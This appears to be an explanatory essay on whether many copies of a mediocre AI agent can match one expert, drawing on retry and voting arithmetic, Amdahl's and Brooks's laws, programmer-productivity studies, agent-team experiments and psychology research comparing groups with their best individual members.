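# Whether many copies of a mediocre AI agent can match one expert

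## The question and the arithmetic of many workers

An AI agent is a program that pairs a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Because the model is software, anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of the same agent at once. A company that would need years to hire and train a thousand engineers of middling ability can start a thousand instances of a middling model in minutes. This raises a new version of an old question about labour: whether many agents, each worse than an expert at some task, can together do what the expert does.

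A *copy* is one of several running instances of the same AI model. Copies differ only in the instructions and material they receive and in the randomness of the model's word choices. A *sub-expert agent* does a task less reliably than a human expert or a stronger model, or cannot do it in one attempt. The label depends on the task, so the same model may be sub-expert at designing a compiler but better than most people at translating a letter.

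"Match" also needs defining. A group may produce work as good as the expert's, finish as soon, or cost no more, and it can do one of these without the others. Fifty agents that each spend an hour on the same problem may reach the expert's answer within that hour but use fifty hours of computing.

Some experiments on agent teams compare many copies of a model with one copy of the same model, which measures the benefit of adding copies. Others compare many weaker agents with a stronger model or a human expert. Only the second kind directly tests whether many mediocre agents can match an expert, since ten copies can beat one copy by a wide margin and still fall far short of an expert. The resources each side uses also matter. In an *equal-compute comparison*, the team and the single agent may use the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) or the same amount of money. Without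 such a limit, a team may win because it used more resources, which a single agent could perhaps have used just as well.

The answer bears on how governments might regulate AI, because some proposals set their limits by what a single system can do. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. It would still allow composite systems whose components all fall well short of AGI, even if the whole is general and highly capable, provided that people keep strict control of the whole. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, treat such a combination of limited parts as a danger. They argue that general capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and that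 people may not notice at once. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis and a coordinator writes the summary. This group gains from having agents with different tools, whereas copies of one agent mainly add more workers.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025), a paper on unequal access to AI agents, comes closest to stating the claim directly. It argues that several competent but limited agents may outperform one more advanced agent, particularly when they use diverse models, prompts, tools or roles. Forecasting automated research requires putting a number on this claim. If a laboratory can run 100,000 agents that each fall somewhat short of a good researcher, the forecast depends on whether they are equivalent to 100,000 researchers, a few hundred, or a single assistant.

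Many workers can take on a task in three basic ways: they can all try it, vote on the answer, or split the work. Each way has a simple formula, which rests on an assumption that may not hold for a real task.

### Retrying

Let *p* be the *success rate per attempt*, the probability that one attempt by one agent solves the task. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

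$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 3,466 | 14,978 |
| 0 | no number suffices | no number suffices |

For small *p*, the number of attempts needed is about 0.7/*p* for an even chance of at least one success and 3/*p* for a 95% chance, so an agent with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many attempts. An agent that almost never succeeds can therefore still solve the task if it tries enough times, but an agent with *p* = 0 never will, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. At a success rate of 0.3%, a thousand attempts all fail about 5% of the time, so a thousand failures do not rule out a rate that high. At that rate, ten thousand more attempts would produce about thirty successes.

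Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the formula for language models and checked it against data from 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over a set of problems behaves differently because *p* varies from problem to problem. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 20% chance of success on half the problems in a set and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average success rate is about 10%, and applying the formula to that average would suggest that fifty attempts solve more than 99% of the problems. They would actually solve nearly all of the easier problems and about one in twenty of the harder ones, or about 52% overall.

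The same slowdown appears when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *n* attempts is then 1/(*n* + 1), so solving 99% of problems takes 99 attempts, eleven times the 9 needed to solve 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, the average failure rate falls as a power of *n*, instead of exponentially, exactly when enough problems have success rates close to zero and those rates follow a particular distribution. A few near-impossible problems can therefore dominate the average at large *n*, even though the failure rate on each one falls exponentially.

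The formula measures *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one of many attempts solves, even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Picking out the correct answer requires a *checker*, which is whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a vote or a person. Without one, somebody who picks one of the 149 answers at random is still right only 2% of the time.

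An imperfect checker also causes more errors when right answers are rarer. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right about 67% of the time at *p* = 2%, but only about 9% of the time at *p* = 0.1%. Further attempts do not improve these figures, because the checker keeps accepting wrong answers at the same rate, so its quality limits how accurate many weak agents can be.

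With a perfect checker, retrying can match an expert on quality, and also on speed if all the attempts run at once. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/*p* attempts on average, or fifty at *p* = 2%. At that rate, it is cheaper than an expert who always succeeds only if each attempt, including the check, costs less than a fiftieth of the expert's fee.

### Voting

Where nobody has a checker, a group can still vote. The founding result here comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, a group chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and the voters' chances of being right are independent of one another. Then the probability that the majority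 is right rises with group size (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For an odd number *n* of voters it equals

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k},$$

which adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half the voters are right. The intuition is that of a biased coin. Over many tosses the share of heads settles near the coin's bias, and if the bias is above one half, heads end up in the majority.

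If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. Matching an expert who is right 95% of the time takes nearly 70 such voters, or about 6,800 voters who are each right 51% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is correct only about 2% of the time.

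Voting and retrying suit different agents. Retrying works at any success rate above zero, provided there is a checker that can recognize a correct answer. Voting needs no checker, but when there are only two possible answers, the agents must be right more than half the time. When there are many possible answers, they can be right less often, because the correct answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are spread among the others.

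The theorem depends on voters making errors independently, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Voters who never communicate can still rely on the same misleading evidence. Copies of one model share all their training, so they are prone to *correlated errors*: they make mistakes on the same questions, and a vote does not cancel those mistakes.

The theorem requires competent voters, but an average accuracy above one half does not guarantee that a majority vote will do well. If voters are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, each averages 60%. A majority vote of 101 such voters gets almost all of the easier questions right but only about 2% of the harder ones, for a total of 51%, which is worse than any one of them would do alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem's limiting conclusion, that huge groups become infallible,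 as untenable for much the same reason. Some questions come with misleading evidence, and most people are more likely to get those wrong than right.

### Dividing the work

Retrying and voting give every worker the whole task, while *decomposition* splits it into parts that different agents can do. Its most direct benefit is speed. The classic limit on that speedup goes back to Amdahl (1967), a short paper in which Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued for single fast computers over machines made of many processors. He observed that housekeeping (moving and managing data) had taken up about 40% of executed instructions for a decade. He thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and housekeeping appeared to be inherently sequential. On those figures, parallel machines could reach at most five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

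The paper contains no equations, but its argument became the formula now known as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job must run in sequence and *N* workers split the rest evenly, the job finishes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}.$$

With *s* = 10%, 16 workers give a speed-up of 6.4 and 100 workers give 9.2. No number of workers gives more than 10, because the sequential tenth of the work still takes a tenth of the original time.

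Amdahl also compared one strong machine with two weaker ones. Computer performance at the time grew roughly with the square of cost, so a single system with twice the hardware could in principle run four times as fast. Two ordinary processors sharing a memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware, because of the switching between them, and ran only about 1.8 times as fast, because they interfered with each other. The shortfall is an early measurement of *coordination overhead*, which for AI agents means the time and compute spent dividing work, communicating and merging results. The square rule described 1960s hardware and does not necessarily apply to the prices of AI models.

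Amdahl's cap applies to a job of fixed size. In a caption to a 2007 reprint of the paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that larger problems can shrink the sequential share to almost nothing. If a tenth of the original job is sequential and stays the same while the divisible part grows sixteenfold, sixteen workers do 0.1 + 16 × 0.9 = 14.5 times as much work in the original time. This helps someone who wants to test a million chemical compounds, but it doesn't get one particular proof finished any sooner.

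Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on AI agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave teams of one to five copies of the same model twenty small programming jobs and assigned each copy its jobs in advance. In one version eighteen of the jobs were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in the most sequential version sixteen depended on one another. For five workers, the law sets maximum speed-ups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 on these versions. The measured speed-ups came out in the predicted order, with almost no gain on the most sequential version. Even on the most divisible version, they fell significantly below the maximum, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the three models tested. The experiment compared the finishing times of many copies and one copy of the same model, without holding compute equal, so it measures speed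 and doesn't show whether a team can match an expert. When the researchers let the agents choose their own jobs, the teams had problems common in networked computers, including conflicting changes and communication overhead.

That difference shows that the formula assumes the parts are known in advance and take no time to hand out. In a *lead and workers* arrangement, one agent splits up the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Any time the lead spends on this while the workers wait counts toward the sequential share. If the hard part of a task is working out how to divide it, the lead needs the expert's skill and the number of workers hardly matters.

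Amdahl's law also assumes that every worker can do every part, which is doubtful for sub-expert agents. Splitting a job improves quality only where the parts are easier than the whole, and small errors add up. An agent that gets each of twenty parts right 97% of the time will get all twenty right in only 54% of runs. With a perfect checker on every part and up to three independent attempts at each, the same agent would get the whole job right more than 99.9% of the time.

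## Software projects and Brooks's law

Amdahl's law leaves out the extra work created when people share a job, a problem software managers met early. IBM developed OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 computers, from 1963 to 1966. The project took about 5,000 person-years and had more than 1,000 people at its peak, including writers, machine operators and secretaries as well as programmers. Fred Brooks, who managed it, drew on the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on why large software projects run late.

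One decision Brooks regretted comes close to a test of numbers against skill. Before programmers could build the system, it needed written specifications describing everything a user would see. The manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and he promised to finish on time with the architects coordinating. Brooks chose the 150. Their specifications were three months late, so they took as long as the ten had asked for. They were also much worse than he thought the ten would have produced, and he estimated that their inconsistencies added a year to debugging. However, this is one manager's recollection, and the ten-month figure was only a forecast.

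### Why more people can mean a later finish

A man-month is the work one person does in a month. Brooks called it a myth because managers planned as if people and months were interchangeable. Cost rises with the number of people times the number of months, but progress does not. People and months are interchangeable for picking cotton, where the workers don't need to talk to one another.

Some software work cannot be divided. Brooks compared it to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned, and he thought debugging was often sequential in the same way. His rule of thumb gave a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If only the coding could be shared out, the project would run at most 1.2 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

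New people also have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work to become productive, and experienced staff must stop their own work to teach them. Since every newcomer needs the same training, the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.

Communication grows faster. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to keep in step, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 1,225 for 50. Brooks drew the combined effect as a curve without writing an equation, but a simple one follows from his description. Suppose a job contains *W* person-months of work, each person needs *t* months of training, and each pair spends *k* person-months coordinating. Then *n* people finish in

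$$T(n)=\frac{W}{n}+t+\frac{k(n-1)}{2}$$

months. With *W* = 100, *t* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, ten people take 13.25 months and twenty take 10.75. Forty take 13.25 months again, at four times the labour cost of ten.

Brooks applied this reasoning to a project already behind schedule. Three people should finish 12 person-months of work in four months, but the first month's work takes two months. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. After the third month, five trained people have at least seven person-months of work left and one month to do it. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if the manager had added nobody. His figures do not quite support this. The original three would have finished after five months, while five people with seven person-months left would finish after about 4.4 months. The finish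 dates match only if dividing the work again and testing it more thoroughly add another three person-months. Brooks expected this extra work to be substantial but did not estimate it.

From this example he drew what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduced it with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously".

### Tests of the law

Brooks reviewed the evidence in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, an essay for the book's anniversary edition. The largest study was Barry Boehm's, which covered 63 projects, mostly in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, was about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. A job of 1,000 person-months should therefore take 25 months, and a job eight times larger should take only twice as long. Hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of its cheapest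 schedule, however many people worked on it.

Brooks also described two studies of the law. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated a medium-sized project and concluded that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it. Adding them early is safer, because newcomers slow the work for weeks before they help. Stutzke built a simpler model and compared it with a real project that met its original schedule after managers responded to a delay by doubling the staff. Brooks objected that neither model included the work of dividing the job again, and he kept the law as a "zeroth-order approximation" to warn managers.

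Researchers have also studied whether each developer on an open-source software project produces less as the team grows. Maximilien Ringelmann reported in 1913 that individual productivity falls with team size. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued that output in open-source projects instead grows faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews a later study that also found such gains, in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. The gains began to fade once a team passed ten members.

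The choice of projects may explain part of the disagreement. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, started from 125 million GitHub repositories, most of them personal, inactive or very small, and discarded all but about 1.8 million. They sampled across the range of team sizes, because a random sample would contain almost only small teams. This left 201 active projects with more than 100,000 developers, in teams of 2 to 1,711 people. When they held the pattern of collaboration constant, doubling the team was associated with a 22% to 30% drop in output per developer. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analyses with four software tools and found the negative relationship between team size and output per developer with all four.

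A drop of that size still leaves the doubled team producing 1.4 to 1.56 times as much. If the same rate held, ten times the people would produce about three to four times the output. This is a weaker finding than Brooks's law, which concerns late projects and when they finish. The study also measures the amount of code changed, not its value, and compares different projects at different sizes, so it cannot show what would happen to a particular team that hired more people. Output per developer was lower where developers spent more of their time editing code that others had written, which matters for any group that shares code.

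### One mind and many hands

Brooks thought large teams threatened quality as well as schedules. He considered *conceptual integrity* the most important property of a system. A system has it when the whole reflects one set of design ideas, even if good features are left out. He believed that such a design had to come from one mind, or from very few minds that agreed. He had seen a sharp division of work between a few architects and many builders succeed on the System/360 hardware, and he blamed the troubles of OS/360 partly on the lack of one.

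*The Mythical Man-Month* estimates how long a small group of excellent programmers would have taken to build OS/360, a project that used 5,000 person-years. Brooks assumed ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and another sevenfold gain because a small team needs less communication. They would have needed 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete. On these figures the large team finished years sooner, but the experts would have used only about 100 person-years. Brooks meant both factors of seven as upper limits. He also assumed, for the sake of the calculation, that only mediocre programmers had built OS/360, which he said was far from the truth.

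He combined the two in the *surgical team*, an idea he took from Harlan Mills of IBM. One very able programmer, the surgeon, designs, codes, tests and documents the program. A less experienced copilot knows all the code, discusses the design and can take over in an emergency. The other eight support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolsmith, a tester and a programming-language specialist. The surgeon settles every disagreement, so nobody has to negotiate over the design.

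On a project of 200 people, only the 20 surgeons would have to agree with one another, which cuts the number of pairs who must agree from 19,900 to 190. The surgeons would still need a chief architect above them. Brooks knew of one small trial, which had gone very well, but he supported the larger version mainly by argument.

The surgical team needs an expert as its surgeon. The other members help the surgeon do more but do not replace the surgeon's judgment. A team of only sub-expert agents has no one to fill that role.

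### How much programmers differ

Building a team around one person makes sense if programmers differ greatly, and Brooks relied on a 1968 study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant for evidence that they do. Twelve experienced professionals each wrote and debugged two programs, one to solve a maze and one to evaluate algebraic expressions. The researchers set out to compare working at a terminal with handing in jobs and waiting two hours for results, but found that the programmers differed more than the methods did. Brooks reported best-to-worst ratios averaging about 10 to 1 for productivity. The study's most famous ratio is 28 to 1, which compares 170 hours of debugging with 6.

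The 28 to 1 ratio compares programmers who worked under different conditions. An article in Communications of the ACM says the slow programmer worked in machine language and waited for results, while the fast one used a high-level language at a terminal. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer variability*, added that only eight of the twelve programmers already knew the high-level language. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found a ratio of 14 to 1 after separating those who worked at a terminal from those who waited for results, and 9.5 to 1 after also removing those who had used the low-level language.

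Even a corrected ratio of best to worst tends to grow with the number of people tested, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow. Prechelt therefore compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. He collected 1,491 measurements of 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, and found that the slower half usually took about twice as long, with larger gaps on programming tasks. Many were students, and some had saved time by turning in worse work.

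In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, the most recent study here, Jørgensen held quality more nearly constant by sending solutions back for improvement if they were incomplete or technically poor. The study used four sets of data on developers solving 21 tasks. The more productive half averaged 2.44 times the productivity of the other half. About 30% of the variation came from individual developers doing better on some occasions than on others. A few developers were far more productive than the rest.

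Results from ordinary employment look more extreme. Jørgensen cites records that one company kept for 12 years on almost 200 programmers. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as the rest. Some of the programmers did not work on the system full time, so the figure overstates the difference in ability.

These ratios allow a rough estimate of how many ordinary programmers it takes to match a good one. If the ordinary programmers come from the less productive half and lose output at the rate Gote and colleagues estimated for each doubling of team size, it would take four to six of them to produce as much as one average member of the more productive half. This calculation combines studies from different settings and covers only work that all the programmers can finish, even if some take three times as long. The experiments measured how long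 people took on tasks of moderate size, so they provide little evidence about problems that ordinary programmers cannot solve at any speed.

### Which costs remain when the workers are copies

The largest change is in training new workers. A new copy of an AI agent can read the plan, the code and the project's history as soon as it starts, and no experienced worker has to stop and teach it. The month of training in Brooks's example would shrink to the time it takes to read. But every copy has to read the material, so the compute used for reading grows in proportion to the number of copies.

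Giving every programmer all the information about a project may also be a mistake. On OS/360, each programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best when they see only how to use one another's parts of the program, not the inner details. Brooks dismissed this idea in 1975, but in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years* he wrote that Parnas had been right.

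Shared context also goes out of date as soon as the copies begin to work, because each makes choices that the others have not seen. Even with the same training, one copy does not know what format another has just chosen for a file. The copies must exchange that information or find the conflict when they merge their work, as happened when Mieczkowski and colleagues let small teams of agents choose their own jobs. Copies also cannot work in parallel on steps that have to happen in order.

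Conceptual integrity is harder to judge. Copies of one model probably lean toward similar designs, which might make a program more consistent than one written by many people, but the copies would also be likely to share the same bad ideas.

### A model of people who direct agents

People are still part of most such projects, and Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that better agents make large teams of people less efficient. Liang calls this the "AI-era Brooks's Law". It comes from a mathematical model, with no data on real teams behind its numbers. In the model, *n* people, each working with agents, share a task of size *E* and finish in

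$$T(n)=\frac{cE}{n}+\beta n+\gamma\tau n.$$

Here *c* is the human effort that each unit of the task still needs, *β* is the cost of keeping people's intentions consistent, *τ* is how much agents multiply each person's output, and *γ* is the cost of integrating that output. Adding people shrinks the first term and raises the other two. The best team size is where the two effects balance:

$$n^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{cE}{\beta+\gamma\tau}}.$$

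Better agents reduce *c* and raise *τ*, and both changes make the best team smaller. For a task of size 5,000, Liang chose values for the other quantities and obtained these results:

| Output per person | Best team size | Finishing time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 60 | 84 |
| 5 times | 32 | 63 |
| 10 times | 18 | 55 |

Agents that multiply each person's output by ten therefore cut the finishing time by less than half. In the same model, five people with those agents finish in 107.5 units, while fifty people without AI need 125.

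The results depend heavily on the integration cost, *γ*. If it were zero, the best team with the strongest agents would have 32 people instead of 18 and would finish in about 32 units instead of 55. The model assumes that each person's extra output adds to the burden on the others. If agents could check and merge most of the work themselves, large teams would do much better. Liang also assumes that agents do not learn during a task and that people must supply the judgment for its novel parts. He says the framework is most likely to fail if agents can learn during a task. The model counts people, so it gives no estimate of how many copies of an agent equal an expert.

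### A surgical team made of agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested Brooks's remedy directly with agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. In their Surgical Team Model, a coordinator leads workers with set roles such as design, coding and testing. The workers communicate mostly with the coordinator and rarely with one another, so the number of communication channels grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

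The researchers had the system build five small web applications, including a shop, a birthday reminder and an equipment-lending program. They compared it with MetaGPT, an earlier framework in which agents play roles in a software company, and with Claude Code, a coding agent used as the single-agent comparison. All three ran on the same language model. The score was the share of required functions that worked.

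| Comparison | Functions completed | Tokens per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team against MetaGPT | 84% against 51% | 7,637 against 1,896 | 136 s against 24 s |
| Surgical team against Claude Code | 85.7% against 82.0% | 7,437 against 7,280 | 215 s against 160 s |

The surgical team beat MetaGPT using four times as many tokens, so its structure may explain only part of the win. Against Claude Code, with nearly equal compute, the team scored 3.7 percentage points higher but took a third longer. Most of that gain came from two of the five applications. The team's own scores also varied by more than that between the two comparisons, with 78% of the equipment program completed in one and 100% in the other. The token averages include an implausible entry of 1,174 tokens for an application with more than 800 lines of working code. Overall, the team seems to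 have done about as well as one agent, but more slowly.

Wu and colleagues also tested team size separately, using a different model and 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that, while total tokens kept rising. They treat eight agents as the efficient size, but tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency because an extra agent that did almost nothing would also lower the average. The test did not record whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

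Both experiments compare different arrangements of the same model, so neither shows whether weaker agents can match a stronger one. The arrangement also differs from Brooks's, in which the surgeon was chosen for exceptional talent and wrote the code personally. The coordinator here is no more capable than its workers and leaves the coding to them. A closer test would have a stronger model act as surgeon with weaker models assisting, and compare that team with the stronger model working alone on the same budget.

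## Groups and crowds of people against the best individual

Brooks never learned how his ten architects would have done, because nobody writes the same specifications twice to compare the results. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for more than 80 years by giving both the same tasks, many of them short puzzles.

### Why the best individual is the baseline

A group usually beats the average person working alone, but this doesn't show that working together helped. Suppose 18% of people can solve a certain puzzle. If five people try it separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one solves it. If groups of five solve it 60% of the time, they are more than three times as successful as the average individual but slightly less successful than five people working separately.

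The psychologist Irving Lorge and the statistician Herbert Solomon set out this reasoning in 1955. In their simpler model, a group solves a problem if at least one member could have solved it alone. If each of *n* members succeeds with probability *p*, the group's chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same as the retry formula. Comparing a group's actual success rate with this formula shows whether working together helped or hurt, as it might if the group ignored the member who was right.

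Their other model covers problems that come in stages. The group succeeds if, at every stage, at least one member can do that stage, and different members can supply different stages. If the problem has *s* independent and equally hard stages, the group's chance of solving it is

$$\left[1-\left(1-p^{1/s}\right)^{n}\right]^{s}.$$

If a problem has two stages and each person has a 30% chance of completing each one, a person working alone has a 9% chance of solving the whole problem. With five people working separately, the chance that at least one solves it is 38%. If the five combine their results stage by stage, the chance rises to 69%. A group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, as long as it recognizes the right result at each stage.

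To apply the baseline, experimenters form *nominal groups*. They take the results of people who worked alone, sort them into sets as large as the real groups, and use the best result in each set. Everyone comes from the same pool of participants, so a real group that wins has beaten the best of several ordinary people but has not necessarily matched an outside expert.

### The letters-to-numbers puzzle

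Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found a puzzle on which groups do beat this baseline. In their 2006 experiment, described in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006), 760 students had to work out which number each of the letters A to J stood for, in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposed an equation such as A + B, and the experimenter gave the answer as letters. The solver then guessed the value of a letter and learned whether the guess was right.

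Groups of three, four and five solved the puzzle more quickly than the best of the same number of people working alone, and used more sophisticated equations. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, so the researchers concluded that three was the most efficient size.

Wiley and Jensen (2006) ran a smaller test of the same puzzle in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, with 90 students split into 30 individuals, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three. They allowed ten trials and scored a failure as eleven.

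| Who solved the puzzle | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| One person | 9.7 |
| Best of two individuals | 8.9 |
| Pair | 8.9 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |
| Group of three | 6.7 |

Three people working alone used about 29 trials in total, while a group of three used fewer than seven. Even if each group trial counts as three, because three people took part, a group used only about 20. However, discussion may have made each group trial longer.

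Members of groups of three seem to have checked one another's ideas. About 60% of individuals and 53% of pairs wasted a trial on an equation they had already tried in some form, compared with 20% of groups of three. With so few groups, this difference was not quite statistically significant. In an earlier study, Wiley and a colleague saw members of pairs passively accept each other's statements.

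The members' skill still mattered. Wiley and Jensen gave each student an algebra problem to roughly test their mathematical ability. Groups of three did well if just one member had solved it, while pairs did well only if both had. The single group of three in which nobody had solved it did about as well as people working alone. Each comparison involves one to nine groups, so the results are only suggestive. The paper also describes an experiment by Wiley and Jolly (2003) on a creative task in which specialist knowledge tends to fix people on the wrong approach. Pairs with one knowledgeable and one less knowledgeable person did better than predicted from their individual success rates. Pairs of less knowledgeable people did worse.

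### Recognizing the right answer

In the letters-to-numbers puzzle, a member who has worked out the code can prove it to the others with arithmetic. Psychologists use the term *demonstrability* for how easily a member who has the answer can convince the rest. Laughlin and Ellis listed four conditions for it in 1986. The group must share a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve it. Members who have not found the answer must be able to recognize it, and the member who has found it needs the time and ability to explain it. When these conditions hold, one correct member is enough for the group to get the answer, a pattern researchers call "truth wins".

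In *The more the merrier?*, Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018) compared two puzzles that were about equally hard to solve but not equally hard to check. They recruited 296 people online and gave each of them one of the puzzles, in an easy or a hard version. One puzzle was to find a closed loop that visits every point of a network exactly once, which anyone can check by tracing the loop. The other was a game in which two players take turns moving through a network until one has no move left. To check that a move guarantees a win, a person must consider every possible reply.

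Between 17% and 19% of participants solved the hard version of each puzzle. Everyone then saw a correct and an incorrect solution. Among those who had failed the loop puzzle, 88% accepted the correct solution and 94% rejected the wrong one. For the game, the figures were 36% and 45%, both worse than chance.

Amir and colleagues put these rates into a simulation. A group succeeded if at least one member found the answer, a majority accepted it, and a majority rejected a wrong alternative. On the loop puzzle, larger groups always did better. On the game, performance rose up to 12 members and then fell, because adding members made it more likely both that someone had the right answer and that the majority would reject it.

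The tipping point follows from the jury theorem. Let *p* be the share of members who solve the problem, and *q* the chance that a non-solver judges a proposed solution correctly. If solvers always judge correctly, larger groups keep improving only when

$$p+(1-p)\,q>\tfrac12.$$

With *p* = 10% and *q* = 40%, the left side is 46%, and the simulated groups did best with nine members. Beyond that size, their chance of success fell towards zero. With *p* = 40% and *q* = 30%, the left side is 58%, and large groups became almost certain to succeed. Larger groups can do worse even if nobody argues, slacks off or gets in anyone's way.

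The group decisions were simulated, so solvers had no chance to explain their solutions and perhaps persuade some of the others. The decline also depends on letting everyone judge. Amir and colleagues suggested having a crowd propose solutions and a separate panel of experts choose among them, as one innovation platform does. The experts would then only have to recognize a good solution rather than find one.

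### Working separately or building on one another

Groups also differ in whether their members see one another's work. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared two arrangements of eight people. In one, everyone started from the same point and worked alone, and the group's result was the best final solution. In the other, people worked in a chain, each starting from the solution the previous person left.

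The participants searched for the combination of settings with the highest score. On "smooth" problems, a person could reach the best combination through small improvements. On "rugged" problems, many combinations looked like the best one because any single change lowered the score, so someone who accepted only improvements would get stuck. The researchers also limited skill by letting each person change only three of the settings, or only six.

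Chains won on the smooth problems, and their lead was larger when each person could change only three settings. A person limited to three settings cannot reach a solution that requires changing others, but a chain can combine changes from several such people. Independent workers won on the rugged problems because they explored different directions, so at least one was likely to find a good solution.

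A late mistake in a chain could also throw away everyone's progress, because the chain's result was whatever its last member left behind. About 11% of the time, a participant who tried a worse combination did not go straight back to the better one. The independent workers avoided this risk only because the researchers picked out their best solution, which in effect gave them a perfect checker.

Performance rose with group size for both independent workers and chains, though each added person helped less. Groups also did better when different members could change different settings, and this helped independent workers more than chains. Copies of one AI model might resemble the less diverse groups. Because both arrangements used the same number of people, the experiment shows how best to organize a group, but it did not compare groups with an expert.

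### Which tasks favour teams

Most of these experiments used one or two puzzles, and the choice of puzzle may have decided the outcome. Hu, Watts, Almaatouq and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, therefore compared 20 tasks under the same conditions. The tasks came from a collection of 102 that online workers had rated on features such as whether they have a provably correct answer. The 1,231 participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes, on an easy, a medium and a hard version of each task.

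Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions. They beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26% of the conditions and, on average, in only 5 of the 20 tasks. Group performance ranged from a third of the best individual's to 60% above it. Groups did well at unscrambling words and at making words from a set of letters. They did worst at tasks such as moral reasoning and a reaction game called Whac-a-Mole, where they fell further behind as the game got harder. Groups beat the average person but not the best one at typing and at assigning students to rooms.

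The strongest predictors of a group's advantage were whether an answer could be shown to be correct and whether the task called for creative ideas. Groups also did better when the task could be split into parts, and worse when people could not tell whether a solution would work. For example, groups beat the best individual at making words but not at writing advertisements. Both tasks are creative, but it is easy to check whether a word is real and hard to tell which advertisement will attract more readers. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that pooling different perspectives on an ambiguous problem can be very inefficient and lead to conflict.

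The study did not vary these features one at a time, so some other difference between the tasks may explain part of the pattern. To test their predictions, the researchers fitted a model to 15 tasks and applied it to the other five. Its typical error was 0.28, compared with about 0.4 for a guess that ignored the task. That is a real improvement, but it was measured on only five new tasks, all short laboratory exercises that need little training.

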